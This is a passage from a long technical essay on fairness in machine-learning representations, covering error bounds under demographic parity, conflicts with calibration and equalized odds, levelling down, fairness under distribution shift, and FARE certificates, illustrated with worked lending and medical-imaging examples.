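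| Approval rate in both groups | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30% (approved, would default) | 30 points |
| 45% | 15% (refused, would repay) | 15% (approved, would default) | 30 points |
| 30% | 30% (refused, would repay) | None | 30 points |
| 20% | 40% (refused, would repay) | 10% (refused, would repay) | 50 points |

If parity is only approximate, the bound falls by the remaining gap in approval rates. If the best predictor of A from Z has a balanced accuracy of 55%, that gap is at most 10 points, so the error rates still add up to at least 20 points. The journal version of the paper (Zhao and Gordon, 2022) extends the result to more than two groups, where computing the bound requires a linear program. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a similar bound for numerical predictions, such as income.

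### Who bears the errors

The bound does not determine which group bears the errors. In the table, every approval rate from 30% to 60% reaches the minimum of 30 points, so a bank that wants the fewest mistakes overall will choose a rate based on group size. If group 0 makes up 90% of applicants, approving 60% of each group means a wrong decision for 3% of all applicants, while approving 30% means a wrong decision for 27%. The bank will choose 60%, and its overall accuracy of 97% does not reveal that every error falls on the minority.

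The bound also gives equal weight to refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it and approving one for someone who defaults. In cancer screening, the corresponding errors are an unnecessary scan and a missed tumour, which few patients would consider equally bad.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Petersen and colleagues argue that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in medical imaging. Their case against its necessity runs as follows.

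1. A diagnostic model should predict accurately for every group, and equal error rates may be a reasonable further aim.
2. If a disease is more common in one group, accurate predictions are positive more often in that group, so they reveal something about who belongs to it. A model that predicted breast cancer equally often in men and women would be making needless mistakes.
3. Equal error rates restrict only how many people fall on each side of the cutoff. They do not require the vectors, or the scores computed from them, to have the same distribution in both groups.
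4. A model can therefore meet both aims with a representation that reveals the group.

The fourth step is easy to check with a bank that gives each applicant one of two scores and approves those above 50%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High score, and share who repay | 86% (48 of 56) | 63% (24 of 38) |
| Low score, and share who repay | 27% (12 of 44) | 10% (6 of 62) |
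| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

The scores are calibrated in each group and the decisions satisfy equalized odds, yet anyone who sees a score knows the applicant's group. (The conflict between these two criteria in the first section arises when the same output has to satisfy both. Here the scores satisfy one and the decisions satisfy the other.)

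The case against sufficiency starts from what independence leaves open.

1. Independence compares the distributions of vectors. It does not restrict which person gets which vector.
2. One label often covers different conditions, such as mild and severe disease, and the mix can differ between groups.
3. To make the distributions match, the encoder must then give some patients with different severity the same vector.
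4. Patients who are equally ill can therefore get different predictions because of their group.

Suppose 60 of 100 sick patients in group 0 have severe disease, compared with 30 of 100 in group 1, and the encoder marks each patient as urgent or not urgent. If it marks 45 patients in each group as urgent, the mark is independent of group, but the encoder misses at least 15 severe cases in group 0 and marks at least 15 mild cases in group 1 as urgent. Requiring independence only among people with the same diagnosis does not prevent these errors, because all of these patients have the same diagnosis.

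To match the distributions, a developer has to choose between an encoder that treats similar people differently and one that ignores severity. Petersen and colleagues overstate the last step when they write that only the first kind can match them. If equally ill patients have the same chance of an urgent mark in both groups, the totals match only if severe and mild cases are equally likely to get one. The encoder then treats similar patients alike, but the mark is useless for deciding whom to see first.

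Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that deep networks trained for demographic parity often achieve it by inferring race or gender. The more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover the attribute from the network's internal state. They could also closely imitate such a network's decisions by training one output for the task and another for the attribute, then merging the two. They argue that these methods treat people differently by group and are probably unlawful in many situations in the United States. If Z is independent of the attribute, the same inference could happen only in the layers before Z, where a probe on Z cannot detect it.

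### The conflict with calibration

When two groups have different base rates, no score computed from a representation Z that is independent of the protected attribute A can be calibrated in both groups. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average there equals the group's base rate. But because Z is independent of A, any score computed from Z has the same average in both groups. If the base rates are 60% and 30%, that average can match at most one of them.

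Independence within each outcome class usually has the same problem. If a vector is equally common among repayers and defaulters in both groups, people with that vector repay at their group's overall rate, which is 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, yet the bank gives them all the same score. Only a representation that perfectly separates repayers from defaulters avoids this problem. Similarly, the same hospital risk score could correspond to twice the risk in one group as in the other, and a doctor who interprets it the same way for everyone will overtreat or undertreat some patients.

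### Individuals and smaller groups

An encoder that assigns each person a random number satisfies both kinds of independence. A bank that chose applicants by these numbers would be running a lottery, which treats the groups equally but ignores everything about each applicant. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that demographic parity allows any approval rate from 0% to 100%, as long as it is the same for every group.

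Independence also allows an encoder to assess one group carefully and the other carelessly. Suppose the encoder ranks group 0 by creditworthiness and group 1 at random, and outputs each person's rank within their group. The ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so Z is independent of A. A bank that approves the top 40% lends to the safest applicants in group 0 and to arbitrary ones in group 1. The group 1 borrowers will default more often, which can then be used to justify refusing group 1 in future. Dwork and colleagues called this danger a self-fulfilling prophecy. Within-class independence rules out this encoder, because repayers in group 0 would rank higher than repayers in group 1.

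Independence from a protected attribute does not guarantee fairness to smaller groups within a protected group. Suppose a bank has equally many Black and white applicants, and half of each group are women. It approves every Black woman and every white man, and refuses every Black man and every white woman. Its decisions are independent of race and of sex taken separately, because it approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. A developer can prevent this by treating each combination of race and sex as a separate group, but each added attribute makes the groups smaller and independence harder to test.

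### When demographic parity is the right aim

The argument from unequal base rates assumes that the labels are correct. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) defends criteria that count perfectly accurate decisions as fair, with the example of a court that convicts every criminal and nobody else. But a developer's data would record who was convicted, not who committed a crime.

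Suppose 60 of the 100 people in each group would do well in a job, but past managers recognised only half of the good workers in group 1. The labels then show base rates of 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. A classifier that picks exactly the good workers satisfies demographic parity and makes no real mistakes. Measured against the labels, it has an error rate of 30% in group 1, which is all the error that Zhao and Gordon's bound predicts. It also appears to violate equalized odds, because it selects 30 of the 70 people in group 1 whom the managers rated as poor, and none of the 40 in group 0.

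This is a strong defence of demographic parity, but it needs evidence that the labels are wrong and that the true base rates are close. Parity also does not determine whom to select from each group, so a classifier trained on the managers' ratings may fill group 1's places with the people those managers liked.

Labels can have high error rates. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software that labels a widely used X-ray collection had an F1 score of 54.3% for the label "no finding", measured against radiologists. (F1 is high only if a labeller finds most true cases and is usually right when it assigns the label.) This figure does not show that the errors favour one group, but it is a reason to check the labels before treating a difference in base rates as real.

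Petersen and colleagues accept that demographic parity may also suit the distribution of scarce goods. In the earlier example with 60 and 30 qualified people per hundred, suppose there are only 40 places for the 200 applicants. If every place goes to a qualified person, 50 qualified people miss out however the places are divided between the groups, so giving 20 to each group adds no mistakes. The remaining objection is that qualified individuals have different chances of a place, 33% in group 0 and 67% in group 1.

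### Independence within each outcome class

A developer who trusts the labels can avoid the base-rate problem by requiring independence only within each outcome class. This requirement guarantees equalized odds, and a perfect predictor satisfies it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared it with overall independence on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. For the results below, they enforced each requirement with the strongest setting of Fair Normalizing Flows, a method from Balunović and colleagues that gives each group its own encoder. To enlarge the difference in base rates, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between the groups in how far the average prediction is from the actual rate.

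| Data and training | AUC for the task | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census, within-class | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Adult, independence | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
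| Adult, within-class | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Oedema on X-rays, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema on X-rays, independence | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema on X-rays, within-class | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the Dutch data, training for full independence made the error rates far more unequal than ordinary training did and lowered AUC by 0.19. Within-class training barely lowered AUC and slightly reduced the equalized odds gap. It reduced that gap on every dataset except one, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases in a class.

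Full independence did better in the experiments than the theory might suggest. On the oedema task it halved the equalized odds gap and lowered AUC by only 0.01, and the gap also shrank on the other X-ray task and on COMPAS. None of the methods achieved exact independence, and probes still recovered the attribute from the X-ray vectors with an AUC of 0.62 or more. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with such methods came from incomplete removal, which discourages a network from relying on the attribute more than the task requires. They recommend reducing unnecessary encoding of the attribute and see no reason to prefer full independence to the within-class version. But within-class training left most of the gap in positive predictions on the Dutch data, which a developer with good grounds for demographic parity would count as a failure.

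### Levelling down

A method can also close a gap between groups by making decisions worse for the group that was better off. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in the other. Developers could raise the second figure to 80%, then close the remaining gap by missing more cancers in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. They explain that it happens when a method maximises accuracy while requiring equality, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group to the other group's level. Evaluations usually report only the gap, so readers cannot tell how each group's results changed.

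In the standard case, the disadvantaged group at least gains something, but in some experiments no group did. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data against an adversary that tried to predict gender. Their totals imply the following error rates.

| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Error rate, men | Error rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% |
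| 1 | 11.3 points | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Both groups' error rates rose at every step shown. Zhao and Gordon's bound does not explain the increase, because the base rates differ by 19.7 points and the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5. Most of the gap closed at little cost, and the heaviest weight then added about 3 points to each group's error rate for almost no further gain. (If the gap closed because more women received positive predictions, some people would count that as a benefit, which error rates do not register.)

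Zhao and Gordon also prove that matching the groups' distributions brings their error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. These conditions evidently did not hold on Adult, where the difference between men's and women's error rates was 11.5 points without the adversary and 11.2 with the adversary at its heaviest weight.

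Enforcing equalized odds directly can have the same effect. On chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues tested an adversary and two penalties that match the groups' scores within each outcome class. Large weights on these terms closed the gaps in error rates but greatly reduced AUC and calibration, and no weight improved overall performance for any group. No method they tested did better for the worst-off group than balancing the groups in the training data.

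Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that existing fairness methods, including an adversarial one, lowered accuracy even for the worst-off group when classifying faces. They argue that large networks fit the training images almost perfectly, so error rates on those images are already equal across groups and a penalty for unequal rates has nothing to correct. The unfairness appears on new images, where the network is less accurate for one group. When they instead generated extra training images for whichever of four groups was doing worst, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

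In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) go further and prove limits on what fair representations can achieve when the training and test data come from the same distribution. They doubt that the approach suits tasks where performance matters most.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 networks on one X-ray collection. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Removing age adversarially closed this gap while keeping AUC similar, and the result held when the researchers judged networks by the AUC of the worst-off group. They searched many settings for the best compromises, whereas the damage in Zhang and colleagues' study was greatest at penalties heavy enough to remove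 the gaps entirely. The compromises still had drawbacks that AUC does not measure. For the label "no finding", networks with more equal error rates tended to have lower average precision, lower F1 and larger differences in calibration between groups.

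## Whether fairness carries over to new tasks and populations

The 2013 promise that data cleaned once can be reused for any purpose does not hold even with exact independence. Independence means that each vector occurs at the same rate in both groups, and those rates depend on who is in the groups as well as on the encoder. Petersen and colleagues call independence a property of a model "applied to a particular dataset". Every statistical fairness criterion has this limitation, but it is more serious for a credit bureau, which may never learn who its customers' applicants are.

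### Two pools of applicants

Suppose the bureau's encoder gives each person one of two vectors, "high" or "low", and half of each group in the bureau's data gets "high". A bank then advertises loans to group 0 through accountants and to group 1 through a debt advice service. It approves every applicant whose vector is "high".

| | Group 0, high vectors | Group 1, high vectors | Gap in approval rates |
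|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's data | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | None |
| Bank's applicants | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 points |

The encoder is the same in both rows, but only the first population satisfies independence. Lechner and colleagues prove that any decision rule that doesn't treat everyone the same is extremely unfair on some population.

1. Take any rule that approves some people and refuses others, and pick anyone in group 0.
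2. If someone in group 1 gets the opposite decision, pair the two. If nobody in group 1 does, the person who gets the opposite decision must be in group 0, so pair that person with anyone in group 1.
3. Imagine a population in which half the people are like one member of the pair and half are like the other. The rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

This argument applies to every representation except one that gives everyone the same vector, which is useless. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but it is based on the worst case, so a bureau can't use it to estimate how large the gap will be at a typical bank.

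One example from Lechner and colleagues makes the problem look more common than it is. The training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The different group proportions alone do not break demographic parity, because each approval rate is calculated within one group. A gap between the approval rates appears when the mix of people within a group changes.

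### Two tasks in one population

Keeping the population fixed is not enough to guarantee that classifiers built on a representation will satisfy equalized odds on new tasks. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks in the same population and a representation that allows perfect predictions for both. They state that if base rates differ between the groups for either task, some classifier on the representation must violate equalized odds for at least one task.

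Suppose a bank wants to know who will repay a loan and a landlord wants to know who will stay for three years. The vector encodes both facts about each person and nothing else.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repays and stays | 45 | 30 |
| Repays and moves | 15 | 10 |
| Defaults and stays | 10 | 15 |
| Defaults and moves | 30 | 45 |

Every classifier on this vector satisfies equalized odds for repayment. Even a bank that approves exactly the people who will stay approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups. But the vector does not guarantee equalized odds for staying. A landlord who accepts exactly the people who will repay accepts 82% of the group 0 members who would stay and only 67% of the group 1 members who would.

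The general proof uses the same two rules. The bank's rule is fair only if both groups have the same ratio of stayers to movers among repayers and, separately, among defaulters. The landlord's rule is fair only if the ratio of repayers to defaulters among stayers is also the same in both groups. These three ratios determine what share of a group falls into each of the four combinations of repaying or defaulting and staying or moving, so the groups must have equal base rates for both tasks.

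The theorem has one exception that the paper does not state. If the first task is to predict repayment and the second is to predict default, their labels are always opposite. Only two of the four label combinations then occur, and none of the ratios relates one to the other. An encoder that outputs only whether someone repays allows perfect predictions for both tasks, and every classifier that uses only this output satisfies equalized odds for both, whatever the base rates. If both labels of each task occur in both groups, this is the only exception for two different tasks.

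Lechner and colleagues also claim in a corollary that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for every task in a fixed population. Their proof changes the population, so it does not support that claim, and the support for the fixed-population case comes from the theorem. The exclusive-or example also shows that a contrived task can break equalized odds even when the population stays the same. The theorem's main limitation is that it requires perfect accuracy on both tasks. Lechner and colleagues leave extending it to imperfect predictions for future work.

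### Three kinds of user

The landlord in the example broke equalized odds by using a strange rule. A landlord who simply predicted who would stay would have made no mistakes, and so would have satisfied equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues therefore define a fair representation differently for three kinds of user.

| User | Aim | The representation is fair if |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | To disadvantage a group | Every classifier on it is fair |
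| Accuracy-driven | To make as few errors as possible | Every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair |
| Fairness-driven | To be fair and reasonably accurate | At least one classifier on it is fair and accurate enough |

Both impossibility results concern malicious users, whom the 2013 promise was meant to guard against. The definition for accuracy-driven users is weaker and assumes that they find the most accurate classifier. Lechner and colleagues note that it may not protect against a user who has only a limited sample to learn from.

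Adding a feature can never make a representation safer against a malicious user or harder for a fairness-driven user to work with, because either user could ignore the feature. By that third definition, the original loan file is at least as good as any representation computed from it, so cleaning the data has no benefit.

More information can make an accuracy-driven user's decisions either more or less fair. One of Lechner and colleagues' examples has twelve people, three for each combination of group and outcome. In lending terms, the most accurate bank approves all six repayers and wrongly approves one defaulter from each group. A new feature is equally common in all four combinations, so it gives no information about group or repayment on its own. Combined with the existing features, it lets the bank identify the wrongly approved defaulter in group 1 but not the one in group 0. The bank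 now makes fewer mistakes, but it wrongly approves a third of defaulters in group 0 and none in group 1. If the existing features had led to a mistake only about the defaulter in group 1, the same new feature would have closed the gap between the groups.

### Combining the vectors with other data

A bank that buys vectors usually has its own information about applicants. Lechner and colleagues construct two features such that every classifier using only one of them satisfies equalized odds, but the two together reveal the group completely, like the earlier pair of numbers that match in one group and differ in the other. If the bureau sells one of these features and the bank already has the other, the bank can identify each applicant's group, even though an audit of the bureau's feature will find nothing wrong.

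Some methods for achieving independence make this kind of combination easy. Suppose the encoder outputs each person's income rank within their own group. Incomes are normally distributed with a mean of 40,000 in group 0 and 30,000 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10,000 in both. Someone who earns 35,000 is at the 31st percentile of group 0 or the 69th percentile of group 1, so a bank that has the rank and a payslip can work out the applicant's group. A classifier can predict group with 50% balanced accuracy from rank alone and at most 69% from income alone, but with 100% from both together.

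Outcome labels are another kind of outside data. He and colleagues describe a hospital that uses its own patients' records to train an attacker, then applies it to other patients in a shared dataset. They recommend testing against an attacker who also has the task labels, even if the data holder does not plan to release them. This gives the attacker at least as much information as any version of the release would.

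Combining data types may be less worrying in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that demographic parity and equalized odds stayed stable when image and text embeddings (vectors from large pretrained models) were added to patient records. The classifiers were trained for accuracy on two prediction tasks, so this result is little evidence about what a malicious user could do with the same data.

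### What survives a limited change

Lechner and colleagues allow the population to change in any way at all, but a small change can do only limited damage to demographic parity. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the total variation distances between the old and new distributions of Z in each group. No rule's approval rate in a group can change by more than that group's distance, so

largest new gap ≤ largest old gap + δ₀ + δ₁.

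If a representation Z was independent of the protected attribute A, and each group's distribution of Z then shifts by 0.05 in total variation distance, no classifier that uses only Z can have positive prediction rates that differ between groups by more than 10 percentage points. But estimating the size of the shift is as hard as testing independence. A classifier trained to tell old representations from new ones gives only a lower bound on the shift, so the shift may be large even if that classifier fails.

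For a single classifier, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) finds that demographic parity is potentially most sensitive when a group's approval rate is near 50%. The reason is easiest to see if the shift makes some kinds of people more common and others rarer. Give each person in the old group a weight w for how much more common people like them become, with an average weight of 1. If the old approval rate is r, it changes by at most

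standard deviation of w × √(r(1 − r)).

With a standard deviation of 0.2, a 50% approval rate can change by 10 points and a 2% rate by only 2.8 points. But a 2.8-point increase would more than double the 2% rate, so highly selective decisions are still fragile if ratios matter.

### When only the base rates change

In some changes of population, a group's base rate rises or falls, but people with the same group and outcome look the same as before. A recession might cause more defaults in one group without changing what a typical defaulter's file looks like. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a classifier's error rates in each group then stay exactly the same, so equalized odds carries over. Demographic parity usually does not. If a group has base rate p, and the bank approves a share t of its repayers and e of its defaulters,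 then

approval rate = p·t + (1 − p)·e.

The bank in the earlier example approved 50% of each group, which in group 1 meant approving 85% of repayers and 27% of defaulters. If group 1's base rate falls from 40% to 20%, its approval rate falls to 38% and a gap of 12 points opens. Parity would last only if the change in the base rate p, multiplied by (t − e), were the same in both groups. That would be a coincidence unless the classifier doesn't distinguish repayers from defaulters at all (t = e).

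The bank can also use this equation to estimate the new base rate before anyone has repaid or defaulted, because it knows the new approval rate and the old values of t and e. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates new base rates in this way or a similar one, then chooses a cutoff for each group that restores parity. The bank must know each applicant's group to use this method, and the parity comes from the bank's correction rather than from the vectors.

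Parikh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for representations. If a representation is independent of group membership within each outcome class, it remains so when base rates change, so every classifier that uses the vectors still satisfies equalized odds. Overall independence does not carry over. In an experiment, they trained encoders on data with equal base rates, then deleted 75% of the positive cases from one group in the test data.

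| Training | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rose from 0.02 to 0.19 | Not given |
| Within-class independence | Rose from 0.01 to 0.32 | Went from 0.05 to 0.03 |

This guarantee is useful to a bureau whose customers all predict the same outcome. It does not cover a new task, because a different Y divides people into different classes. It also fails if, for example, a recession makes reliable borrowers miss payments on other bills, so their files look different from those of earlier reliable borrowers.

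### Tasks that the representation predicts well

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, ask what a data owner can guarantee for unknown tasks when the population stays the same. If Z is independent of A and also determines Y exactly, then Z and Y together are independent of A. The vectors therefore reveal nothing about the group within an outcome class, and every classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. (This is only possible if the base rates are equal, so it is consistent with the impossibility theorem.)

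They also prove an approximate version. Let α be the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors, and let β be 1 minus the distance between the vectors of people with positive and negative labels. A small β means that the representation can predict the task well. Each of seven measures of unfairness, covering approval rates, error rates and calibration, is then at most

C × max(α, β),

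where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the groups' sizes. The exclusive-or task gets no useful protection because the representation cannot predict it at all, which makes β equal to 1.

The data owner cannot calculate β or C for a task nobody has thought of yet, so a bureau could not offer this as a guarantee on its product. The researchers argue that users are unlikely to deploy predictions for tasks with a high β because the predictions would be inaccurate, but that seems too optimistic. Courts have used risk scores to predict reoffending despite their modest accuracy. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks predicted reoffending on COMPAS with an AUC of only 0.71.

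### When a change of population is the reason for removal

Developers sometimes remove an attribute because they expect the population to change. Jones and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognise skin lesions. If skin colour happens to be linked to the diagnosis in the training data, the network may use it as a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

Removing information about the group provably cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test populations are the same. Removal is effective if an ordinary encoder would have kept that information, and harmless if it loses no information about the label. An ideal encoder keeps information about the group only if it helps to predict the label in training. If the test population is the same, that information helps there too, so removing it loses information about the label.

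The proof depends on this ideal encoder, which discards everything irrelevant to the task. Real encoders keep much more. For example, features from the network trained on everyday photographs still revealed race in X-rays. Removing this extra information could be harmless even if the population stays the same. The theorem still shows why developers should state which link between group and label they expect to disappear. If the link is real and persists, removing group information may do nothing but reduce accuracy.

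### Fairness across hospitals

In the largest test of real shifts, Yang and colleagues tested their 3,456 networks, trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. The team measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a network missed disease, and correlated the gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute.

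| Correlation between the gaps | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness at other hospitals was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs across age groups, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For detecting collapsed lungs across groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

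A network can become unfair on a new population if its error rate rises more for one group than for another. One network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly reported "no finding" at almost the same rate for sick men and women. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

The same study contains the best evidence in favour of removing attributes. Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a network using only the Boston data, then measured the chosen networks' fairness in 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and attribute. On average, choosing the network whose vectors revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps in the outside collections than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap in those collections. Both results make sense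 if the networks had learned shortcuts that held only in Boston.

The p-values for these comparisons, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 combinations, which share datasets and networks. An average improvement is also compatible with the impossibility results, because gaps at a particular hospital can still be large.

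### Embeddings reused for many tasks

Developers now routinely reuse foundation models, which are large encoders trained on broad data, by keeping the encoder fixed and training a small classifier on its embeddings for each new task. *FoMoH* (2025) tested such embeddings of health records on many clinical tasks, using two datasets. The foundation models had a better average fairness rank than models trained separately for each task. Performance still differed between groups, however, and an average rank does not show how large those differences are. The researchers tested each model on the same dataset they had pretrained it on, so the result covers new tasks but not new populations.

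*FairSplit* (2026) tests transfer to a new task more directly. The method keeps only part of an encoder's output (552 of 768 numbers in one experiment) to reduce unfairness between groups. The researchers trained and tuned it on one task, using embeddings of celebrity photographs from three general-purpose encoders, with gender as the protected attribute. On a second, related task, every fairness measure improved for all three encoders, and the classifiers kept at least 95% of their average precision. This is good evidence that some of the benefit can carry over between tasks, but both tasks used the same collection of photographs, and the results cover only the classifiers tested.

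Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from embeddings of chest X-rays, then trained classifiers to detect 14 findings at once. Erasure reduced the differences between age groups in how often the classifiers called sick patients healthy. However, the researchers deliberately fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure rather than build a usable protection. The result therefore does not show that the improvement would carry over to patients not used to fit LEACE.

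## Certificates that bound the unfairness of every later classifier

A failed probe gives only a lower bound on BA*, the balanced accuracy of the best possible predictor of the protected attribute. A credit bureau that sells vectors needs an upper bound, because a bank using only these vectors cannot have a gap in approval rates above 2 × BA* − 1. A certificate is an upper bound on BA* that the bureau can compute from its own data, with a stated probability that the bound holds. A 2023 method produces such certificates, but only for encoders that sort people into a limited number of cells.

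### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues, who developed that method, set out five requirements for a practical certificate and checked earlier work against them.

1. It must hold with high probability for the dataset the developer actually has. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021) prove a bound that holds on average over possible datasets, which gives no assurance about any particular one.
2. It must allow for the dataset's limited size. Madras and colleagues and McNamara and colleagues fail here because they only approximate the best attacker. McNamara and colleagues left finite samples to future work.
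3. It must not assume anything about the distribution of the data. Kairouz and colleagues (2022) can compute the best attacker only for special cases, such as mixtures of normal distributions.
4. It must not assume anything about the later classifier. Feng and colleagues (2019) cover only attackers whose output changes gradually as the vector changes, and the best attacker often switches abruptly. More recently, *FairSSL* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that covers only linear classifiers.
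5. Someone must have computed it on real data and obtained a useful value, which at the very least means a gap below 100 points. Most earlier work fails this too, often because nobody can calculate the bound exactly.

A company that keeps its vectors private could relax the fourth requirement, since it knows which classifiers it will run. The credit bureau can't.

### Counting people in cells

If every applicant has a unique vector, the bureau cannot count how often each vector occurs in each group. Jovanović and colleagues' method, FARE, solves this by allowing the encoder only k different outputs. (The 2013 method also had a fixed number of prototypes, but it released each person's probabilities over them, which can take endlessly many values.)

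FARE's encoder is a decision tree. It splits people repeatedly by questions about single features, and everyone who ends up in the same cell gets the same vector. In one tree with six cells, one of the cells held all graduates over 24 who worked in science, business or management. The tree chooses each split to minimise

(1 − γ) × Gini(Y) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(A)).

Gini is 0 when a cell contains only one kind of person and 0.5 when it is split equally between two kinds. The first term therefore favours cells that predict the task label, and the second favours cells that mix the protected groups evenly. The developer sets the balance between the two terms with γ.

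Let pᵢ be the share of people in cell i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of that cell who belong to groups 0 and 1. If the groups make up shares q₀ and q₁ of the population, then

BA* = sum over cells of pᵢ × max(aᵢ / 2q₀, bᵢ / 2q₁).

For each cell, the best attacker guesses whichever group has the larger share of its members in that cell. The developer doesn't know these shares exactly but can put confidence limits on each.

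The three-valued representation from the second section had a worst possible gap of 10 points. Suppose the developer has three separate samples of 10,000 people. FARE allows a 5% chance of error overall and divides it among three steps.

1. The first sample, which the developer also used to build the tree, contains 5,000 people from each group. Allowing a 0.5% chance of error, each group makes up at least 48.6% of the population. Dividing a cell's share by 2 × 0.486 is the same as multiplying it by 1.029.
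2. The second sample gives the group shares within each cell. The tree has never seen these people, so it cannot have adapted to their quirks. The developer calculates an upper limit for each share, allowing a 4% chance that any of the limits is wrong, and multiplies it by 1.029.

| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1 | Share of the larger group | Upper limit | Limit × 1.029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,500 | 2,000 | 55.6% | 57.4% | 59.1% |
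| b | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| c | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60.0% | 62.4% | 64.2% |

3. The third sample shows how common each cell is. If the proportions are again 45%, 30% and 25%, the average of the last column is 58.8%. A margin for sampling error, with the remaining 0.5% chance of being wrong, raises this to 58.9%.

The certificate is therefore 2 × 58.9% − 1, or about 18 points. With at least 95% confidence, no classifier on these cells can have a larger gap in approval rates, whoever builds it and whatever it predicts.

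The true worst gap is 10 points, so almost half of the certificate is an allowance for uncertainty. If the developer knew the groups' sizes exactly, the certificate would fall to about 15 points, but larger samples help more.

| People in each of the three samples | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 points |
| 10,000 | 18 points |
| 100,000 | 12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 11 points |

### Certificates on real data

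Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on US census data, with income as the task and sex as the protected attribute, and on Health, a set of about 218,000 patient records. On Health, the task was to predict a score for other illnesses, and the attribute was whether the patient was over 60. A classifier trained on one representation reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured gap of 26.2 points between the groups, and the certificate bounded the gap at 39.1 points for any classifier trained on that representation.

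They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half to predict the task and half to discriminate as much as possible. Some of the classifiers trained only for accuracy were more unfair than the network in the original test, but all 24 stayed below the certified bound.

A limit of 39.1 points is still weak protection. In Balunović and colleagues' experiments on Health, an ordinary classifier with no protection had a gap of 39 points, so the certificate guarantees only that a bank trying to discriminate will do no worse than an ordinary bank did before. The limit does improve the worst case, since Balunović and colleagues estimated that the most discriminatory classifier on the original records could reach a gap of 99 points.

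Using fewer cells or giving fairness more weight can produce smaller certificates. The table comes from a test of how the maximum number of cells affects the results.

| Priority | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
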